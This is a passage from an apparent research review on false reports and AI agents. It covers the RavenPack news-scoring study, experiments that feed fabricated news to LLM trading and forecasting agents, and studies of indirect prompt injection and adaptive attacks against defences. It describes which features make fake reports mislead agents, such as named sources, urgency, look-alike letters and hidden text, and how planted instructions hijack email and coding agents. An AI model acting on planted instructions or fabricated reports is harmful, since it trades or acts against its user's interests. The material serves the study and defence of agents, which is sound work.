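A trader who checked the source of the post would have found that it came from the energy secretary's real account. The AP tweet and the Dow Jones headlines would also have passed this check. The anonymous accounts that spread the tariff rumour would have failed it, but an agent that trusted only established news organisations would have received the same claim from CNBC a few minutes later. Waiting for a second outlet would not have helped, because Reuters had taken the story from CNBC.

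Source checks work better against imitations. Jones describes a 2015 case in which Twitter's shares rose by more than 8% after a fake Bloomberg News story claimed that the company had received a $31 billion takeover offer.

### Using a program's mistakes to measure its influence

In all five incidents, people and programs could see the same false report at nearly the same time, so the price record does not show how much each moved the price. The same problem arises with genuine news, because if a share rises after software has scored an article as good news, traders may have reacted to the score or to the article itself. Von Beschwitz and colleagues separated these effects by studying articles that the software had scored wrongly.

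The data came from RavenPack, the news-scoring service. Its software judges whether an article is good or bad news for a company and gives each company in the article a relevance score from 0 to 100. A company that buys another scores 100, while the bank advising on the deal typically scores about 20. RavenPack advised its clients to use only scores of 90 or more, which was sensible because share prices did not react, on average, to articles with lower scores.

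RavenPack launched this service in April 2009 and released improved versions in 2011 and 2012. It also ran each version on old articles going back to February 2004. The researchers could therefore compare the score that traders had received for an article with the score from the latest version, which they treated as correct. They sorted articles into three main classes:

| Class | Score traders received | Later, corrected score | Expected price reaction |
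|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 90 or more | 90 or more | Fast and lasting |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 or more | Below 90 | Fast, then reversed |
| Missed | Below 90, or none | 90 or more | Slower, but lasting |

On 23 May 2012, the software company SPS Commerce issued a press release about an award it had won from NetSuite, a larger software company. The news mattered little to NetSuite's shareholders, but the old software wrongly gave it a relevance score of 96 for NetSuite, compared with 20 from the later version. NetSuite's share price reacted immediately, and part of the move reversed after 30 seconds.

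The researchers had no records of who traded, so they used reaction time to tell machines from people. They assumed that nobody can read an article, think about it and place an order within five seconds, and that two minutes is enough for a person to do so. They left out articles published when the market was closed or in the first or last 20 minutes of trading. To avoid overlapping reactions, they also left out any article about a company that another article had mentioned in the previous 15 minutes.

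### What happened after wrongly flagged articles

In the first seconds, prices moved about as far after wrongly flagged articles as after correctly flagged ones. The moves after wrongly flagged articles began to reverse after about 30 seconds and were mostly gone by the end of two minutes, while those after correctly flagged articles lasted. The researchers concluded that programs had traded on the wrong score and that human readers had then corrected the price.

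This pattern appears in a graph of average prices, but the statistical test for it is less decisive. Articles that both versions had scored as irrelevant were not a suitable comparison group, because the wrongly flagged articles were still more important. The researchers instead compared the wrongly flagged articles with articles of the same class from before April 2009, when no trader had the scores.

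After the launch, prices moved further in the direction of the software's good-or-bad judgement during the first five seconds. The difference was statistically significant, at 0.47 to 0.56 basis points (hundredths of a percent), depending on which other factors the analysis included. Over the rest of the two minutes, prices moved back by an estimated 0.60 to 0.67 basis points, but this reversal was not significant and could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the lack of significance to the small number of wrongly flagged articles, 20,588 in eight and a half years.

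Comparing the years before and after the launch also has a weakness that more data would not fix. Automated trading was spreading during the same years, which could have made early reactions larger even without RavenPack.

### Faster reactions and less liquidity

Comparing correctly flagged articles with missed ones avoids this weakness, because both kinds appeared in the same years. Both were relevant to the company, but only the correctly flagged ones reached traders with a high score. The period from April 2009 to September 2012 had 314,570 correctly flagged article-company pairs and 7,342 missed ones.

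For example, when the biotechnology company Genzyme announced a share buyback in May 2010, the software flagged it correctly, and much of the price reaction came within five seconds. The software failed to recognise Internet Capital Group when it reported a buyback in January 2010, and the company's share price did not respond for about 30 seconds.

To measure this across all the articles, the researchers calculated what share of the price movement came early:

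$$\text{Speed}=\frac{|r_{\text{early}}|}{|r_{\text{early}}|+|r_{\text{late}}|}$$

Here $r_{\text{early}}$ is the price change up to five seconds after the article, and $r_{\text{late}}$ is the change from then until two minutes after it. The average was 13.2%. A correct flag raised it by 1.3 percentage points, or about a tenth. The share of trading volume in the first five seconds also rose, by 0.5 percentage points from an average of 5.8%. Prices also moved in the direction of the software's judgement, which suggests that traders were following its reading of the news and not just noticing that an article had appeared.

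Trading also became more expensive in those first seconds. The gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best quotes rose more after correctly flagged articles than after missed ones, and so did the price movement per dollar traded. If costs would otherwise have stayed the same, the estimates correspond to an increase of roughly 5% in the gap and 6% in the price movement. This fits the explanation that slower traders hold back after a release. An agent that reacts within seconds would therefore be trading when liquidity is temporarily worse.

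Traders also seem to have learned when to trust the software. Its judgement of whether news was good or bad moved prices more in industries where it had predicted price reactions well over the previous six months. A record one standard deviation better increased this effect by 57% to 100%. A good record may therefore make the software's next error more costly, because traders will stake more money on its judgement.

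### Testing the years before the service existed

The software may have missed certain articles because they were unusual, perhaps less important or harder for anyone to understand. Prices would then have reacted slowly to them anyway.

The researchers tested this with articles from February 2004 to March 2009, before the launch. They sorted them into the same classes, using scores that RavenPack produced later. No trader could have acted on those scores at the time, so any difference in reaction speed would have had to come from the articles themselves. They found almost no difference, with an estimate of -0.01 percentage points, compared with 1.3 after the launch. The pre-launch estimate stayed close to zero when they left out the financial crisis.

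The other results do not pass this test as well. Before the launch, the first measure of trading costs was already higher for correctly flagged articles, by about a third of the later difference, although this earlier difference was not statistically significant. For trading volume, the change between the two periods was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The evidence that machine reading makes prices adjust faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces liquidity.

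The researchers also can't be sure what traders saw during the first 17 months, because RavenPack could not supply the exact version its clients used then. They used a later version that the company described as very similar. If the two differed, some articles are in the wrong class, which would probably make the estimated effects too small.

Von Beschwitz and colleagues kept these conclusions in the version published in a finance journal in 2020, describing the price distortions as small and quickly corrected. They also report that the software affected prices most when it read press releases. In 2018, they attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for algorithms to interpret. In the published version, they attribute it to the software's ability to see through the releases' positive spin. The two explanations have different implications for accuracy, but in both cases traders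 were reacting fastest to what companies said about themselves.

### Half a basis point and 76%

The extra movement in a $50 share after a wrongly flagged article was at most about a quarter of a cent. United's share price fell more than 13,000 times as far in percentage terms.

Part of the gap comes from averaging. The share price did not change in the first five seconds after most of the relevant articles in the study, so a tiny average effect could include a few much larger jumps. The estimate also covers only one news-reading service. Other companies sold similar scores and some trading firms built their own software, so von Beschwitz and colleagues think the total effect of machine reading is probably much larger.

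The study also involved a different kind of error, in which software misjudged how much an ordinary news article mattered to a particular company. Anyone who opened the NetSuite press release could see within seconds that it was mainly about another business, whereas someone who opened the AP's tweet would have had to look elsewhere to learn that it was false. The reversal after 30 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how quickly markets correct false reports.

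The five incidents can't show how often false reports cause trouble. Journalists and economists wrote about them because prices moved dramatically. A false headline that traders ignored would have attracted much less attention, so the average damage from false reports is probably far smaller than these cases suggest. The incidents do show that a single false report can move a whole market within minutes, and that experienced people sometimes pass one on. CNBC's anchors broadcast the tariff headline even though they had doubts about it.

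The RavenPack study provides the stronger causal evidence about machine reading because it compares similar articles that differed in the score traders received. Its reassuring finding that distortions were small depends on slower, more accurate readers who were ready to trade against the mistake. A modern language model would probably make fewer errors like the NetSuite one, since it can usually tell which company a press release is about, but this would not protect it from a convincing false report.

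## Experiments that feed AI agents false reports

To test how a false report affects an AI agent's decisions, researchers run the agent on real market data, then run it again with a fabricated item added to its news and compare the decisions. Market incidents don't allow this comparison because no one can observe what would have happened without the false report.

### The same decision with and without a false item

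Wang and Saxena collected roughly 10,000 decisions in this way. Their agent follows price trends and makes each decision with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested it on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Microsoft and ExxonMobil. The agent received prices, news, technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices and trading volume), its current holding and its available cash.

Without any false item, the agent chose to buy five of the stocks and to hold on the other ten. It owned no shares at the start, so holding meant doing nothing. Wang and Saxena then added one fabricated item and ran the agent ten times on each stock. The attack success rate is the share of these trials in which the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

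A language model can give different answers to the same input, which alone might have explained the changed decisions. As a check, the agent ran 150 times without a false item, with the same small amount of randomness as in the attacks, and made its original decision every time. This rules out chance, but the agent might still have changed its decision in response to a harmless extra item.

False reports succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs. Injected instructions, such as orders to ignore the trading rules, succeeded in 14% of 3,000 runs. A quarter of those instructions were orders to misuse tools, and the agent had no tools, but excluding them raises the success rate only to 16%.

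The difference fits the agent's task, since a false report gives the agent news to trade on, while an order to abandon the trading rules conflicts with that task. The ranking might differ for an agent that can read email and send files.

Specific breaking-news claims succeeded most often, at 79%, followed by fabricated panels of indicators at 65% and vague statements about investors' mood at 51%. Two of the breaking-news claims, including a false report of a chief executive's arrest, changed the decision on every stock in every run.

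Selling would be sensible if such a report were true. Wang and Saxena did not run the agent on reports of real arrests, so their success rate measures how strongly the agent relies on news, not how well it can tell true reports from false ones.

### What made a false report work

For one version of the arrest claim, the success rate fell from 100% to 0% when Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the words that conveyed urgency. Describing the report as unconfirmed cut the rate by 60% to 80%. The agent apparently responded to signs of credibility that a forger can easily add.

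The test was small, with one stock for each claim and five runs for each wording. One phrase that counted as a source also reported an event of its own, so removing it may have weakened the claim itself as well as its credibility.

The effect also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A fabricated panel of indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy. Part of that gap arises because success meant changing the decision, and the fake indicators favoured buying, which gave an agent that already planned to buy no reason to change. Breaking claims, by contrast, changed 100% of decisions to buy and 69% of decisions to hold.

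The same definition probably explains why invented good news worked better than invented bad news. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of weak earnings changed 22%. An agent that owns no shares and does not plan to buy any has no reason to change its decision when it reads bad news. When the agent already owned the stock, false bad news never changed its decision, but only because it was going to sell anyway.

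Success rates also ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. The agent planned to hold both stocks, so its plans can't explain that difference. In a test on five stocks, a cautious trading setting reduced the average rate from 70% to 28%. The setting protected only the three stocks that the agent was about to hold. For the two it was about to buy, the rate was still 70%.

When Wang and Saxena showed the agent false news about one company while it was deciding on another, the news changed only 7% of its decisions. Investors did worse in 2008, when they sold shares in four other airlines after the false report about United. The main exception for the agent was Nvidia. False news about Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed about a third of its decisions on Nvidia.

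In one test, the researchers surrounded the false item with up to 240 other headlines, and it still succeeded every time. However, they wrote those headlines as general commentary on the economy, and none contradicted the false report. The test therefore can't show what the agent would have done if it had also read a denial or a genuine article showing that the chief executive was still at work.

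### Larger models and other vendors

On a set of five attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65% of runs and the larger GPT-4o in 44%. Fabricated indicators never misled GPT-4o, which could check them against the real ones, but breaking claims still worked on it 93% of the time.

GPT-5, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, changed its decision in 45% of runs. Each of these rates comes from 75 runs, so the results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ by a single run. The two models had different weaknesses. GPT-5 ignored the breaking claims on the two stocks where it held no position, but on the other three they succeeded in about 72% of runs. Fabricated indicators misled it 60% of the time.

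In most of their tests, Wang and Saxena placed the false item after the genuine news, under a label marking it as adversarial. No real attacker would do that. They therefore ran another test in which the item appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. They used 12 false reports that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini and tried them on four models from three companies:

| Model | Success rate with the label | Success rate when blended into the feed |
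|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 46% |

Tests using only labelled items would have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 appear immune. The blended item also moved from the end of the feed to the beginning, so the label may not account for the whole difference. GPT-5 was tested only with labelled items, so its 45% may understate its weakness.

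All these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. A model might also do better if it could search for other sources, which this agent could not do.

### Teams of agents

Wang and Saxena used eight stocks to test three trading systems that divide the work among several agents. On those stocks, false reports changed 75% of a single agent's decisions.

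The most resistant team had three analysts, who separately assessed the company, its price pattern and the mood of investors. An aggregator combined their assessments, and a trader acted on the result. False reports changed 9% of this team's decisions, compared with 28% for a chain in which a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to a trader.

Debate among the agents gave almost no protection against the false report. When three analysts formed their own views, discussed them for two rounds and passed the whole discussion to a trader, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. Wang and Saxena think the discussion created an apparent consensus around the false report. The tariff rumour of 2025 gained false confirmation in a similar way.

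These rates compare each team with what a single agent would have done. The rates are 10% for the team with an aggregator, 31% for the chain and 84% for the debate when each team is compared with its own decisions without the false item.

The aggregator team's low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the team recognised false news. The false claim appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trader received a more cautious summary and did not act on it. The team's analysts all read the same feed, so none had an independent source. The same caution might have led the team to ignore a real arrest. The researchers checked whether the team was just reluctant to trade, and found that it traded as often as a single agent on ordinary news. But both traded on only one stock in eight, too few to reveal a modest difference.

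### Changed decisions and lost money

An agent that changes its decision because of a false report can still make money. Wang and Saxena ran their agent through two months of real prices for six stocks, starting with $10,000 and able to borrow another $10,000. A single false item made little difference to the final balance. When they repeated false good news throughout the period, the agent put about $16,000 into the stock each time and finished an average of $1,309 ahead of the same agent given clean news. Most of that gain came from Micron. Repeated false bad news cost the agent an average of $309.

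The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but later price movements determined whether they made money. The owner also took on more risk. With repeated good news, the account's largest fall from a peak was on average 7.9 percentage points larger.

In another test, a trading agent earned less when it was given false news than when it had no additional news. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave an agent $5,000 to trade about 100 large US stocks through one October. It earned 7.81% without the additional news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% when they added fabricated stories about crises and breakthroughs. Genuine news also led the agent to take bigger risks, at one point holding 80% of its portfolio in a single stock, compared with a maximum of 39% without the news.

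A different agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with the false news, and its largest loss from a peak was under 1%. Yan and colleagues attribute its steadiness to that structure. The agent also kept only 27% of its money invested, so less of it was at risk. Their comparison doesn't include a run of this agent with genuine news, so it can't show how much the false stories cost it.

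Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested headline changes that a human reader would not see. They built a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's assessment of headlines. In one attack, they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the system failed to link the headline to the company. In the other, they added hidden text that made good news look bad to the language model. Each simulated attack affected one stock on a single day in a 14-month period.

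With genuine headlines, the system earned 19.22%. The look-alike letters reduced that return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, or about $36,700 on the $1 million it managed, and the hidden text reduced it by 3.18 points. A single day could have this much effect because a missed or mistaken trade changed how much money was available for later trades. The system still made a profit, so an owner would probably not have noticed the reduction.

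The most harmful attack lowered the return by 17.7 points, and the one with the best outcome raised it by 4.58 points. Both came in February 2024, at the start of the simulation, when a change had the longest time to affect later trades. The two methods also had their worst result on the same stock and day, although one hid good news and the other reversed it. Part of the loss may therefore come from the system's sensitivity to any early change in its trades.

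A person reviewing these headlines would have approved them. A program could do better by deleting text that readers can't see and converting look-alike letters to ordinary ones before the model reads the headline. This filtering would not help against a false report in plain text.

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful attacker, which learned from the agent's reactions and rewrote genuine news to mislead it. The attacker could also alter the agent's instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading, it changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%), but the agent's return fell only from 23.50% with clean news to 22.27%. Three simpler attacks changed fewer decisions, yet the return rose to between 39.86% and 52.73% under them.

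When Liu and colleagues also gave the agent a summary of recent price patterns and what had followed similar patterns in the past, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11. Such a summary may help when a false report conflicts with past prices, but a report of a sudden arrest might not conflict with them.

### Forecasts from an archive of false articles

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the false item directly to the agent, but an attacker who publishes an article can't be sure that any agent will find it. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with systems that search an archive of 17.4 million news articles, summarise the most relevant ones and estimate the probability of an event. It used 500 questions whose answers were already known, such as whether Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025.

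They then added articles written by a language model. When a system had originally put an event's probability below 50%, one false article pushed it above 50% in 56% of cases. Five articles did so in 74% of cases and ten in 89%. In the Tether example, five articles raised the estimate from 15% to 95%.

Their controls were stricter than Wang and Saxena's. When they ran the same system twice with no false articles, 12% of forecasts crossed the 50% line by chance. Adding five balanced articles on the topic pushed 30% of the eligible forecasts above it. Any additional coverage made these systems rate an event as more likely, so only about 44 percentage points of the effect of five false articles came from their false content.

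Selecting sources more strictly did not protect the forecasts from false articles. The system rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the false articles averaged 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. When Lu and Zhang kept only the highest-rated articles, they removed more genuine articles than false ones. This made the forecasts more accurate when there was no attack, but false articles shifted them further.

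In Lu and Zhang's test of a forecasting system, naming a well-known news agency as the publisher made no difference. This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's test of a trading agent, where the arrest claim failed without a named source. Wang and Saxena conclude that attribution affects a trading agent but not a forecaster. The two tests also differed in method, since Wang and Saxena removed a source from the text of the claim, while Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's label on the article. The forecasting system turned each article into bullet points before making its estimate, and the label may have been lost at that stage.

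Lu and Zhang also made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. With one false article, the attack's success rate fell to 18%, close to the rate at which forecasts changed by chance. With five, it was 52%, because the false articles often outnumbered the genuine ones. Combining forecasts helps only while most of them come from genuine articles.

The forecasters were weak to begin with. Lu and Zhang measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where zero is perfect. Their best system with access to news scored 0.184 before any attack, which is worse than the 0.127 it would have scored by giving every question a probability of 15%, the share of events that happened. All the systems used small models, and larger ones may be less likely to accept false reports.

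### Success rates that measure different things

The experiments don't support ranking these attacks by their percentages. Wang and Saxena mention the 26.67% from Liu and colleagues alongside their own claims that worked every time, but this doesn't show that a simple false headline is almost four times as effective as an attack that learns.

| Experiment | How the false content arrived | What the researchers measured | Result |
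|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item added to the agent's news | Change in action or number of shares | 62% of runs |
| Lu and Zhang | One article added to an archive | Forecast rising above 50% | 56% of eligible questions |
| Liu and colleagues | False news every day, plus altered instructions | Buy, sell or hold decision different from a clean run | 26.67% of days |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Look-alike letters in genuine headlines | Headline no longer matched to the company | 99.1% of headlines |
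| Yan and colleagues | False stories during one month | Investment return | 5.26%, compared with 11.59% |

Each result depends partly on what the agent forecast or planned before it saw the false report. A 45% forecast has to rise much less than a 5% forecast to cross 50%. If an agent already planned to buy, a false report that favors buying won't count as having misled it. A 99.1% failure rate in matching headlines to companies measures an error at an early stage, and the financial loss depends on the rest of the system.

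Wang and Saxena's main test treated every decision separately, while Liu and colleagues' agent kept its holdings and memory from day to day. A false report could therefore change that agent's decision weeks later, or an early change could lead to later ones that had little to do with the news on those days.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, misreports a result of the Bitcoin experiment. It says that 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but Liu and colleagues define that figure as the share of the items the agent retrieved that were fake. If an agent retrieved ten items and seven were fake, the rate would be 70%, however many fakes the attacker had written.

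Ranking the attacks fairly would require testing each one on the same agent and the same decisions, with the same measure of success and the same control, preferably a harmless item of similar length. Liu and colleagues compared their method with three others on the same 60 days, but it beat the next best by only three decisions.

### Whether agents would all move together

The same 12 reports misled models from three companies, which is the most direct evidence for Wang and Saxena's claim that one false report could move many agents at once. Lu and Zhang also found that articles written by one model could mislead a forecaster built on another. Five such articles pushed 76% of eligible forecasts above 50%, compared with 32% for balanced articles.

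These results show a shared weakness, but not that the agents would all act on the same report. In the test with blended headlines, the four models changed their decisions in 60%, 70%, 72% and 46% of runs. If their errors were independent, all four would change together in only

$$0.60 \times 0.70 \times 0.72 \times 0.46 \approx 0.14$$

or 14% of cases. If they made mistakes on the same reports, the figure could be as high as 46%. Wang and Saxena give only the separate averages, which fit either possibility.

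All four models also followed the same trading rules. Real owners would give their agents different instructions, and the agents would hold different shares. In the experiments, the trading setting and the agent's existing plans affected the response, so a real population of agents should react less uniformly.

The agents that reacted mostly moved in the same direction. In a test of 22 invented events, 87% of the changed decisions matched what the attacker wanted, and most of the others were cancellations of a planned purchase after bad news. After a false report of an arrest, a market might therefore have many agents selling, many doing nothing and few buying, so sellers could still struggle to find someone to trade with. Vague claims about investors' mood had no such consistent effect, with only 52% of changed decisions matching what the attacker wanted.

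*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Hansen and Lee reran classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models as the participants. Participants receive private information about an investment and can also see the market's trend. They herd if they follow the trend when their private information points the other way. The language models relied mainly on their private information and herded less than people had.

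The two findings are compatible because agents can move together without copying one another. Suppose 1,000 agents ignore what the others do, and each uses a different news source that is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 100 agents act on false news at any one time. If all 1,000 use the same source, they all act on false news 10% of the time, and none of them do the rest of the time.

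Less herding could still limit the damage after a false report. In one account of the 2013 Associated Press hack, programs that merely followed the market made the fall worse. Agents that relied on their own information would be less likely to join the selling if they had not read the report themselves.

That protection may depend on what their owners tell them. Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. The models herded in cases where following others was the best choice. Hansen and Lee think this kind of herding can improve market discipline, though it may still affect financial stability. Most people who give an agent money to trade want it to make a profit, so the models' behaviour without such guidance may be a poor predictor of how they will trade.

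Other experiments also give mixed results. Haoyang Liu, in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, noted that AI could either reduce herding, because programs may have fewer human biases, or reproduce those biases. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI traders' habits resembled those of people and together produced familiar market patterns. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Agents that do this could all follow the same false rating even if they ignore what other traders do.

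Results from a single model may also be a poor guide to a market with many. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that behaviour varied widely between models in a laboratory market with six agents and 50 rounds of trading. Earlier experiments suggested that AI traders would calm markets, possibly because those experiments included too few kinds of agent.

The trading experiments with false reports all replayed historical prices, which stayed the same however many shares an agent bought or sold. After RavenPack's software misjudged an article, other traders appear to have pushed the price back within two minutes. The replays can't show whether enough traders would do the same if thousands of AI agents had acted on one false report.

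## AI agents that obeyed instructions hidden in what they read

Injected instructions succeeded in only 14% of runs against Wang and Saxena's trading agent, which could do nothing except choose trades. An attacker could make an agent do much more if it can also read a mailbox, open web pages or run code. Most of the evidence about such agents comes from tests, but researchers have found the same weakness in products that people use every day, and in one case an attacker seems to have exploited it.

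### Why a model can mistake data for an order

A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the model's input at step $t$ of a task as

$$H_t = (s,\ t_u,\ a_{1:t-1},\ o_{1:t-1})$$

Here $s$ is the developer's standing instructions, $t_u$ is the user's request, $a_{1:t-1}$ is everything the agent has done so far, and $o_{1:t-1}$ is everything its tools have returned, such as emails and web pages. The model chooses its next action by predicting what should follow the whole sequence. Only $s$ and $t_u$ come from people entitled to instruct the agent, but a sentence anywhere in the sequence can change the prediction.

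Developers add markers to show where the user's instructions and the data begin, and they train models to favour those instructions over anything in the data. But the markers are text in the same sequence, so an attacker can imitate them. Models learn to favour the user from examples, so this preference may fail on text unlike those examples. A simple mail program doesn't have this problem because it displays a message but can't carry out a request written in it.

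A planted instruction also stays in the sequence after the agent has read it, so it can affect an action many steps later.

Telling the agent to ignore every command in its data would make it much less useful, because people often want an agent to follow the installation steps in a file or deal with the requests in an inbox. Refusing to continue whenever something looks suspicious isn't a good answer either. He et al. contrast injected instructions with jailbreaks, in which the user makes the harmful request and the agent only has to refuse it. In an injection attack, the user's request is legitimate, so an agent that stops defeats the attack but leaves the user's work undone.

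### From a fixed test to a public competition

The best-known early test was AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It combines 97 everyday tasks, such as paying a bill or answering email, with injected instructions to make 629 test cases. Attacks worked on the best agents of the time in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the data. Developers have used AgentDojo since, but its original attacks are fixed and public, so a defence can score well by recognising those particular ones.

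Some competitions pay people to invent new attacks on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from spring 2025 with 44 scenarios, which allowed attacks both through chat and through instructions planted in data the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that covered only planted instructions, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000.

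In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary job and the participant wrote one piece of the data it would read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant wrote a marketing email, trying to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it.

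Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of that, so the rates don't show how often attacks succeed in daily use.

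In another respect, though, the rates understate how effective attacks are. They count every failed draft, but a real attacker can test drafts in private and send only one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked against the same model again at least half the time. A tested message is therefore far more likely to succeed than the 0.5% rate for untested ones.

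An attack message tested on one company's model may also work on other companies' models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks that had beaten the Chinese model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A population of agents faces a similar risk from a false report, which could mislead several vendors' models at once.

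### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The competition mostly tested models on their own, but many products add a separate defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against injected instructions and others against jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker feedback on each attempt. A program proposes a piece of text, the researchers score how the defended system responds, and the program writes new versions of the most promising attempts. The attacker can also know how the defence works. This is a normal assumption in computer security, because a defence that depends on keeping its workings secret tends not to last.

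Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Two try to keep the model focused on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the data. Their failure rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The failure rate of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo tasks.

Nasr and colleagues also tested four separate detectors, which did little better. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like routine office text, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

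On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and used different tests for different defences, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the 12 defences. The results still make it hard to trust a low attack success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks.

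### One attempt or two hundred

AI companies now publish some results for repeated attack attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes one test with fixed attacks and another with an attacker trained to attack the model.

The fixed test used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest of other companies' models and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of those models. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts.

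The single-attempt figure is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. In 23% of the runs, an older Anthropic model answered instead because the run had triggered a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests. This seems to have made little difference, since the older model failed about as rarely.

The trained attacker did much better. Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competitions, trained an attacking system on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then tested it against newer Claude models with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. Anthropic also repeated the test with probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting.

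| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios hijacked at least once | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios hijacked with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 in the fixed test but did much worse here. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could easily have picked the wrong model for a coding agent.

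The successful attacks were also unevenly spread across the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each, with a 2.05% chance of success per attempt, would have hijacked Fable 5.1 in about 39 of them, even with the probes. The actual number was 18, so some tasks are probably much riskier than the average and others much safer.

A model's vulnerability also depends on what it is doing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that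 an OpenAI model rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

Few real attackers can practise on the exact task they want to hijack and then make 200 attempts unnoticed, but they can send one message to many people. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that email would hijack one assistant on average. However, copies of the same model reading the same email are not independent trials, so it is more likely that almost none obey or that a great many do.

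Anthropic released this model's successor in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figures are for the previous version.

### When more training attacks gave less protection

Developers try to make models better at resisting hidden instructions by attacking them automatically and training them to ignore the attacks that worked. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes doing this with more attacks, and more varied ones, than earlier work. Training on more successful attacks could plausibly make an agent safer.

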